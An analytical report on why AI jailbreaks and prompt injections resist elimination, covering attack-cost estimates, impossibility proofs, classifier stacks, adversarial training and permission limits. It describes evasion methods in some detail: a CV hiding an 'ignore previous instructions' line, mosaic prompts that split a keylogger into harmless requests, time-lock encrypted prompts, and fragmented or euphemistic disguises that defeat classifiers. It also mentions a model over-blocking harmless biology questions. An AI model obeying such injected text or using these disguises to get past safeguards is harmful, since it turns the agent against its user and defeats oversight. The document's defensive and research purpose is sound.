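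The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound, because no tested combination worked against either model. Suppose 0.3% of all combinations worked against a model. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing them all. So if 1,000 random combinations all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% work, and that a random searcher would need to try more than 330 on average. Timm and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate the lowest plausible cost. The true cost could be far higher, and random search might never succeed. Because the bound is the same for both models, it can't show which is stronger.

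It applies only to someone who searches in this way. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models but expensive to run on this scale. A serious attacker would probably use those. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much the method matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with either set of combinations, while AISI had found one in six hours, although OpenAI changed its safeguards in between, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, six hours of work is cheap. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts AISI's top salary below senior level at about $195,000 a year, so six hours of work costs roughly $650. That excludes the team's software and its years of practice.

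FAR.AI's figures leave out preparation as well, because FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has its toolkit. The figures also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once a working jailbreak is public, others can use it at almost no cost until the developer blocks it. AISI's ten-minute result came from a weakness that was already public.

The same statistical reasoning applies to the testing of Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on this testing. None had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber capabilities by the time of the statement. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 2,000 hours without one would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one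 takes at least 670 hours on average, about a hundred times as long as AISI needed for GPT-5.5. However, the total is Anthropic's own figure, and it counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It says it wanted such jailbreaks to be very expensive to produce, and relies on monitoring to detect and shut down any that succeed.

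### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the study to propose a minimum requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help from its model with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short. To reach the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers:

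- monitor the model's reasoning;
- monitor its internal activity;
- filter inputs and outputs separately;
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's;
- test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

FAR.AI based the standard on defences that at least some leading developers already run in their products. Failing it is strong evidence of neglect, since publicly described methods would have stopped the attacks. Passing it shows much less, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and, like any static test, can be trained against. FAR.AI says that a pass does not certify a model as secure, and it plans to update the list.

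The standard is also based on what the industry has achieved rather than on how much harm would be tolerable, so a poorly defended model could pass if every developer had weak safeguards. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard to qualify for public procurement. That seems reasonable for excluding the worst-defended models, which matters because an attacker refused by one model can try another. But a government deciding whether to give an agent access to sensitive systems would still need to estimate the harm from the remaining jailbreaks.

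### Whether expert hours are still a useful unit

Expert hours are a natural measure when people write attacks by hand, but much of the work is now automated. The Star describes a chatbot that refused to explain how to make anthrax until AISI staff used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The time this takes depends on the safeguards, but also on how fast the software runs and how much of it the team had already built. In February 2026 AISI announced that automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone who obtains such software may need little expertise.

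Davies accepts that time is "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. He also points out that attackers improve along with defenders. If the 2026 team had much better tools, the similar times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 could hide considerable progress by developers. The measure is weakest for comparisons over time and works better for comparing models that the same team attacked with the same tools in the same period. The difference between ten minutes in one domain and five hours in another, on the same model, is too large to dismiss as noise.

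Another option is to fix the attacker's budget, as Gray Swan's tracker does with its 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test of this kind with adaptive automated attackers, which the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models against attackers that were not used in training. It ran the test without the classifiers and other protections used in its products, so the result covers only the model itself. Fixing the budget deals with automation better than timing the attacker does, but the result still depends on how good the automated attackers are.

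The number of forbidden requests an attacker has to send may be a more useful measure for a defender than hours or dollars, because each request gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. In FAR.AI's random search, about one combination in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and the first stage used 40 requests per combination. Finding one universal jailbreak therefore took more than 600 forbidden requests on average, and more than 2,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's cost formula omits the risk of a ban. If a developer closed accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests, the same search would require many accounts, and the $58 figure would be a serious underestimate. The number of requests matters less if the attacker can practise on an unmonitored model and then use what he learned on a monitored one.

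## Whether the failure rate can reach zero

Many security researchers think that no developer will ever eliminate jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their argument has five premises:

- After training, a model still has some chance of behaving in a forbidden way.
- Some input makes that behaviour likely.
- No filter around the model catches every such input or the output it produces.
- An attacker can find a working input at a cost he is willing to pay.
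- The output can cause harm.

Theorists have tried to prove the premises about the model and its filters. Experiments are needed to determine whether attackers have the resources for the search, and whether the output can cause harm depends on the agent's permissions.

### What training leaves behind

A language model gives every possible next token some probability. Refusal training makes forbidden text less likely but doesn't normally bring its probability to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out what an attacker can do with the remainder. They treat the model P as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

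P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. If a sentence is far more typical of P₋ than of P₊, it shifts the mixture towards P₋, much as new evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, where β measures how much the two components differ. However small α is, enough of these sentences will outweigh it. The theorem gives a sufficient prompt length, in sentences, of

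(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where ε is how close the model comes to the ill-behaved component's level, on a behaviour scale from −1 to +1.

Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, an attacker needs a prompt of 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million, and 6.3 sentences if α is one in a trillion. If training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker would therefore need only about three more sentences.

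The researchers tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, using prompts written by a copy of the model that they had trained to misbehave. The model's behaviour broke down after roughly three sentences, as they had estimated, and a standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They tested disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, not help with weapons or hacking.

The proof assumes that the component P₋ behaves badly after any prompt, that the two components stay distinct as the prompt grows, and that nothing filters the text or adjusts the model's internal activity. It also gives no quick way to find a working prompt, which may be short and still take a long search. The researchers could train their own misbehaving copy because Llama's weights are public, but someone attacking a closed model needs another method. The theorem doesn't predict how often real attackers succeed.

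If its assumptions hold, the theorem covers the text of an agent's tool calls as well as its answers. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't stop the model from producing a forbidden call, but a call to a tool the agent lacks has no effect.

The theorem might not apply if a developer removed a behaviour completely, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. This wouldn't work for the mail assistant, because it has to be able to forward invoices.

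### Instructions and data in one stream

Forwarding the invoices is harmful only when the wrong person asks, so the assistant has to identify the source of each instruction. Conventional software can separate instructions from data, as parameterised queries do for databases. David C points out that fixes for several other classic flaws do the same. For example, some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

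His example of the problem in language models is a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model receives the recruiter's criteria and the CV as one sequence of tokens. The developer can mark where the CV begins, but no mechanism prevents the model from following instructions inside it. Blocking known phrases doesn't solve this, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

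David C's doubt that developers will ever fully fix prompt injection is based on how current models work, not on a proof, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. Even then, users would ask agents to act on what they read. If the user says "do what the supplier's email asks", the email legitimately contains instructions, and the assistant has to judge which of them the user would approve, a judgment that parameterised queries don't require.

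Other specialists share his view. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. David C also draws a comparison with SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time developers had built many websites without protection. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies now add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

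### Why filters miss some attacks

A developer can surround an imperfect model with filters. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect that the filters will always miss something.

One argument that the failure rate cannot reach zero comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is forbidden, so no filter can recognise all malicious code. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but the long struggle to detect viruses suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

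Encryption provides another argument that a filter that checks only the model's answers can't be perfect. Suppose a user tells the model to encrypt its answer with a scheme that he can reverse. The encrypted answer is as harmful as the plain one, but it could look like any innocent text, so the filter must block everything or nothing. This argument doesn't cover a filter that also checks the user's request, because the request includes the instruction to encrypt.

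The third argument does apply to such filters. An attacker can split a forbidden task into permitted parts and request each in a separate conversation, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. To build a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a victim types, he asks for:

- a company email inviting the recipient to download an attachment;
- a function that saves keystrokes to a file;
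- a function that sends a file to a remote server.

An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each have innocent uses, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect how the attacker will combine the results. Developers also permit some of these requests on purpose. Anthropic doesn't try to block all cybersecurity work on Claude Fable 5, because defenders need to search their own code for weaknesses.

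The effort a mosaic attack takes varies enormously. At the extreme, a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, which gives the developer many chances to notice the attack. The attacker also has to know how the parts fit together, and an attacker who knows that well enough may have little need for the model.

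An agent can do some of the work of combining harmless steps into a harmful result for an attacker. Searching the mailbox, looking up an address and sending a message are all permitted actions, but together they can amount to theft. If the agent can only choose one of three delivery slots, the developer can check every possible outcome in advance, but the agent is then useful for very little else.

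Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. This is a realistic assumption, since developers such as Anthropic use classifiers that are smaller than the main model. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that anyone without a secret must do in a long series of steps. The attack works as follows:

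1. The attacker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and computes a key from r^(2^t) mod *n*. Without the primes, this takes *t* squarings, one after another. With them, a few thousand multiplications are enough for a typical *n*, even if *t* is in the billions.
2. He encrypts a forbidden request with the key.
3. He uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random choices that a text generator makes when it writes an ordinary prompt. The result looks like any other ordinary prompt.
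4. The model works backwards from the prompt to those choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter without time for the squarings can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, assuming that the puzzle has no faster solution.

Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist, but not that any company has built one. They accept that their model is contrived, since ordinary models don't decode their prompts this way, but argue that attackers have exploited contrived-looking flaws before. In 2016, attackers used one to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. The proof is a good reason not to call an external filter a guarantee, but it doesn't help estimate how often a particular filter will fail. It also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internal activity, which FAR.AI recommends that developers monitor.

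Another of their theorems shows that harmful outputs can be so hard to recognise that even a filter more powerful than the model misses them. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem matters most for agents with open-ended tasks. For an agent with a few simple tools, some harmful actions, such as a payment above a fixed limit, are easy to recognise.

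### What developers concede

Developers no longer promise complete protection. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company compared jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which no program entirely avoids, but added that vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, quotes a more cautious statement from Anthropic, that perfect resistance is "not currently possible for any model provider". This wording leaves more room for a future solution than "probably impossible" does.

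OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. The company had trained a language model to attack Atlas's browser agent. The model tested each draft injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revised the draft. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but it followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then retrained the agent against the new attacks.

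The experiment supports the premise that attackers can find working inputs, although outsiders would probably have more difficulty because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning. The concessions are weaker evidence, because a company has reason to lower expectations before the next jailbreak makes the news. However, both companies sell agents and would gain from claiming complete protection.

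### Falling rates

0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on one Anthropic model, 91 on a later one and 11 on Fable 5. If failure rates keep falling this fast, a theoretical remainder could hardly matter, but the last drop probably overstates the progress because 0DIN had only a short time to test Fable 5. Mia and colleagues found that models that refuse ordinary harmful requests well may still comply with a deliberate jailbreak, so progress on ordinary requests can also mislead.

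The reply is still partly right. If one attack in a million succeeded and an agent faced 1,000 attacks a year, its owner could expect one successful attack every thousand years. None of the theorems rules out a rate that low.

A failure rate this low is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a tester would need to run about three million independent attacks and see none succeed. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and adaptive attackers broke all twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. A falling failure rate can justify giving an agent more access, but not access that would be safe only if the rate were zero.

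### Guarantees from outside the model

Another reply is that software around the model can give guarantees that the model can't. For example, mail software that sends only to the user's existing contacts stops a hijacked assistant from emailing a stranger, unless the software has a bug. The impossibility results don't contradict this, because they concern judgments about what a text means or leads to, and the mail software only compares an address with a list. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, and David C wants designers to rely more on such fixed rules than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

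The guarantee covers only what the rule forbids. A hijacked assistant could still send a contact a false bank account number or leave an urgent email out of a summary. The owner can add more rules, but each one may also block something the user wants. A deployer can therefore reduce the chance of a particular harm to zero even if attackers can still hijack the model.

If the failure rate can never reach zero, companies shouldn't rely on refusal training and filters alone where a single failure would be intolerable. If one wrong payment could bankrupt a company, a rule outside the model has to cap payments, or the agent shouldn't be able to make them. Companies can still use agents in some workplaces, since they already depend on software with undiscovered flaws. Imperfect safeguards are still useful, because one that stops most attacks prevents most of the harm. David C advises buyers to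 beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for sellers who understand how their product reduces it.

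## Defence in depth: when layers of safeguards fail together

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that it stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the idea with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. Anthropic relies on defence in depth for Claude Fable 5, saying that none of the safeguards is perfect alone but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

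Combining layers of safeguards helps more when the layers miss different attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the usual claim that, if layers fail independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one attack in twenty beats all three layers, perhaps because it uses an encoding that none of them can read. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks, so testing them separately gives the same results as before. But together they miss at least 5%, which is fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if they failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness would not stop any of that 5%.

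For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two layers are tested on the same attacks and each misses 10% of them. Both layers miss 1% of the attacks if their failures are uncorrelated, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still stops nearly half of what the first lets through, but a deployer who multiplied the two miss rates would estimate 1%, less than a fifth of the actual rate.

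Decades ago, software engineers hoped that several independently written versions of a program would rarely fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Safeguards for language models may well share weaknesses in the same way, because many are themselves language models trained on similar text.

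### The layers around a frontier model

Anthropic names four kinds of safeguard around Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

Refusal training, the innermost layer, mostly catches requests that resemble those the model learned to decline. Separate classifiers can catch some of the requests it misses. A classifier may still flag a role-play prompt that gets the model to comply, because it only judges the text and does not take part in the role-play.

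Reviewers can compare many conversations after the fact and may notice a forbidden task that a user has split into innocent parts. But this review comes too late to stop an agent's first harmful action.

Account action, such as a ban, depends on the other layers, because a developer bans only the users whom a classifier or reviewer has flagged. It also does little against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim.

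Some attacks could defeat several of these layers at once:

- An unfamiliar code or metaphor may get past both the refusal training and the classifiers, and a reviewer who searches the logs for dangerous words won't find it either.
- An attacker who splits a task across several accounts avoids the filters and makes the pattern harder for reviewers to see.
- An injected request to forward three invoices can look normal to the model, the classifier and the reviewer alike.

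The invoice request is the most worrying of these for agents. Another layer that judges the same text would help little, but a limit on where the assistant can send mail would still work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of one group of layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic generated their training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

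MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Willison objected to this goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about one in twenty of the attacks that beat the model alone. That share is more useful for judging a stack of safeguards than a classifier's miss rate on all attacks, because the classifiers matter only when the model would have complied. According to The Decoder, the system with classifiers also refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and needed 23.7% more computing power.

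Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version from February 3 to 10, 2025. Four participants got past all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that beat the input and output classifiers together. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across some code and tell the model to reassemble it, so that the question reached the input classifier as harmless fragments. The attacker could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output classifier received what looked like a recipe. Both classifiers failed because each checked only half of the exchange.

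These disguises also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. This large difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that weaken the model less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. The company then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps. The table compares these versions with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. A high-risk break is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

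| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system uses much less computing than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the final system adds less than 1%. The evidence that it protects better is weaker. If it were no better than the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which 2025 figure is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the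 rebuilt design refused only 0.073%.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either the two-stage or the final system. Experts outside the programme found some universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

The final system uses two classifiers in sequence. The first is a probe that reads the model's internal activity and takes very little compute. It monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. An attack that doesn't trigger the probe never reaches the larger classifier, so the two aren't layers in the Swiss cheese sense. Two independent classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if either can block alone, but 19% if both must flag an exchange before the system blocks it. Anthropic reduces this problem by making the probe very sensitive, so that it passes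 on about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

### What a wide classifier margin costs

A developer can also make a classifier miss fewer harmful requests by having it block more requests that are probably harmless. This band of probably harmless requests is called the classifier margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

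- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as breaking into systems as part of a security test;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign use, such as debugging or installing security patches.

The classifiers should block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, and sometimes benign ones, because of their safety margin.

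A margin helps against jailbreaks that only slightly change how a classifier rates a request, because an attacker who gets past the boundary will probably still get something harmless. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was of this minor kind. A margin helps much less if a disguise makes a dangerous request look entirely safe.

After Amazon researchers reported one technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

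The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all requests at launch. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that the system switched its writer to a weaker model when he asked "What is protein?" Tech Jacks Solutions reports Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions, on average, involved such a switch. That average doesn't reflect the effect on a biology student, who would have been switched constantly.

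Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier on August 7. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. It still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research until Anthropic can give trusted researchers separate access.

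Anthropic defends the remaining blocks by pointing out that legitimate and dangerous research can involve the same work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much came from accepting more risk.

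False refusals can be a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because one task may involve hundreds of exchanges. If 0.05% of exchanges were falsely refused and the refusals were independent, a task with 200 exchanges would have about a 10% chance of at least one. In practice, false refusals would probably cluster in tasks on sensitive subjects, so most users would see fewer of them and security staff would see many more.

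### Training on more attacks

Developers also harden the agent itself through adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that work and retrain the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defence than a smaller one.

RL-Hammer and PISmith are automated attackers, language models that learn to write prompt injections by receiving a reward whenever one works. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two attackers yielded similar numbers of working injections, 1,783 and 1,671.

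The researchers retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. In imitation training, it learned to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. The researchers then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. Two of the attacks could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever attack did best. Its last column shows results for a third collection, which He and colleagues built with their own method, PIPETTE.

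| Model and training | RL-Hammer collection | PISmith collection | PIPETTE collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but only one gap is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. The rates are also higher than a deployer should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose these 40 tasks on the basis that simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

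He and colleagues think the collections contained too many versions of the same few tricks. Once an automated attacker succeeds by claiming the user's task is already finished, it gets more reward by repeating that claim than by looking for another weakness. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

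PIPETTE instead gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new strategy. Its collection led to the fewest hijacks in all four tests. The study shows that the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many weaknesses a developer has covered, but it doesn't show that collecting more attacks is harmful, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest of the three.

An agent can also have a low hijack rate but be less useful than before. After imitation training on the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections, Llama-3.1-8B completed about 16% of harmless tasks, down from 40%. PIPETTE's full training method, which teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request, avoided this loss. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of harmless tasks after this training, up from 62%.

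On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the full method also cut the strongest attack's hijacks from 92.5% to 10% of the 40 tasks. However, a small model wrote those attacks and was not instructed to target PIPETTE's defences. A more capable attacker who studied the method might do better.

Repetitive training data could weaken a whole stack of safeguards as well as a single model. If a developer trained both an agent and its classifier on thousands of versions of one trick, each might do well in its own test, but both might miss the same unfamiliar attack.

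### Evidence that layers fail independently

Testing whether layers fail together requires running the same attacks past every layer and recording what each would have done, even when another has already blocked the attack. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) did this for safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked, such as dangerous commands. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

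Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. A less accurate safeguard can therefore add more to a stack than a more accurate one of a kind already in it. Improving a safeguard also doesn't always improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer caught more actions by itself but caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

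Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a part of the test covering unfamiliar kinds of work. The near-independence of rules and judges is therefore weak evidence about deliberate attacks, though it is good evidence about ordinary mistakes.

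Results for probes also differ between recorded attacks and attacks revised against the probe. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, and that combining them worked better. Alotaibi and Ahmed let an attacker revise prompts against a probe that was good at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it blocked none of the attacks. Their probe was much simpler and ran on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, so the Anthropic probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested may be harder to evade. Still, recorded attacks can't show what happens when someone searches for a weakness that both layers share.

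Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a complete stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. One of them, a classifier built from a separate language model, did nearly all the work and reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. They therefore repeated the test without it:

- Multiplying the success rates against the six remaining safeguards would predict about 14%.
- Counting the requests on which every safeguard had failed in separate tests gave 47%.
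- The attacker actually succeeded on 57% of requests against the assembled stack.
- The best of the six safeguards alone allowed 65%.

The five extra layers helped, but far less than multiplying the layers' individual failure rates would suggest. Much of the overlap in failures came from the requests themselves, since some were easy to get answered whatever the defence. Two separate runs of the attack with no safeguards succeeded on largely the same requests. A deployer bears the same risk whether the overlap comes from the layers or the requests, but the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one safeguard with a different kind won't help much if the model answers certain requests too readily.

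The full stack of seven safeguards also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. For 60 of these, at least one safeguard had refused the request when tested alone. The other 23 were refused only when the safeguards ran together. Testing the safeguards separately therefore made the stack look safer and less obstructive than it was.

A convincing test of independence would need attackers who adapt to the whole stack, and enough attempts to measure a small joint miss rate. For the three layers that should together miss 0.1% of attacks, about 3,000 independent attacks would all have to fail, and the result would hold only for the kind of attacker tested. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the classifier let through 3% of one attack and 19% of another, although the second attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget.

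Most published tests cover only some of a product's safeguards. OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra left out the classifiers. Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers covered the model and classifiers together, against people who adapted their attacks, but apparently did not include account bans. Participants made 198,000 attempts on the final system, more than 100 per hour of work. Enforced bans would presumably have cut these attempts short. Tests like these may therefore understate how well a complete product resists jailbreaks.

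A deployer who has only a separate miss rate for each layer shouldn't multiply them to estimate how often all the layers fail together. If the layers were tested on the same attacks, a more cautious estimate is the lowest miss rate among the layers that can block an attack on their own, because the joint miss rate on those attacks can't exceed it.

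## Limits on permissions and on the harm a hijacked agent can do

Refusal training and classifiers mostly make hijacks rarer. Limits on permissions don't change the hijack rate, but they shrink the blast radius, which is the most harm an attacker could do with a hijacked agent's permissions.

Suppose the mail assistant can read all 10,000 messages in its user's mailbox and write to anyone, so one successful injection could expose all of them. If the software lets the assistant read only the supplier's 30 messages while it works on the supplier's request, an injection can expose 30 at most. To get the same reduction from better training, the developer would have to cut the hijack rate by a factor of about 330, say from one in 100 to one in 33,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 100,000 independent attacks without a success. An engineer can confirm the 30-message limit by reading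 the settings and trying a few forbidden calls.

A hijacked agent can do more harm than its list of tools suggests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages to an attacker and then delete them. The attacker can then take over accounts that the assistant was never connected to.

### Four limits, applied to the mail assistant

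NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's red team on a range of agents. The exploitable agents usually had the same weaknesses: too many people could use them, their tools could run any code, their network connections were unrestricted, and they could read passwords and access tokens in plain text. Four kinds of limits address most of these weaknesses.

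**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. To answer the supplier, the assistant needs to read the supplier's emails, search a timetable and send one message. It doesn't need to delete mail or change the forwarding rules, but an assistant that signs in with its user's full account can do both. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. Progent, a system tested in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), generates a least-privilege policy from the user's request and enforces it on later tool calls. A hidden instruction in an email shouldn't be able to widen the policy, because the policy isn't generated from the emails.

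**Isolation** separates the agent from everything else on the machine. If the assistant has to run a script to read the supplier's attached spreadsheet, the script should run in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains the spreadsheet and nothing else of value. NVIDIA adds that the agent shouldn't be able to write to settings files, because another program may later execute what the agent wrote there.

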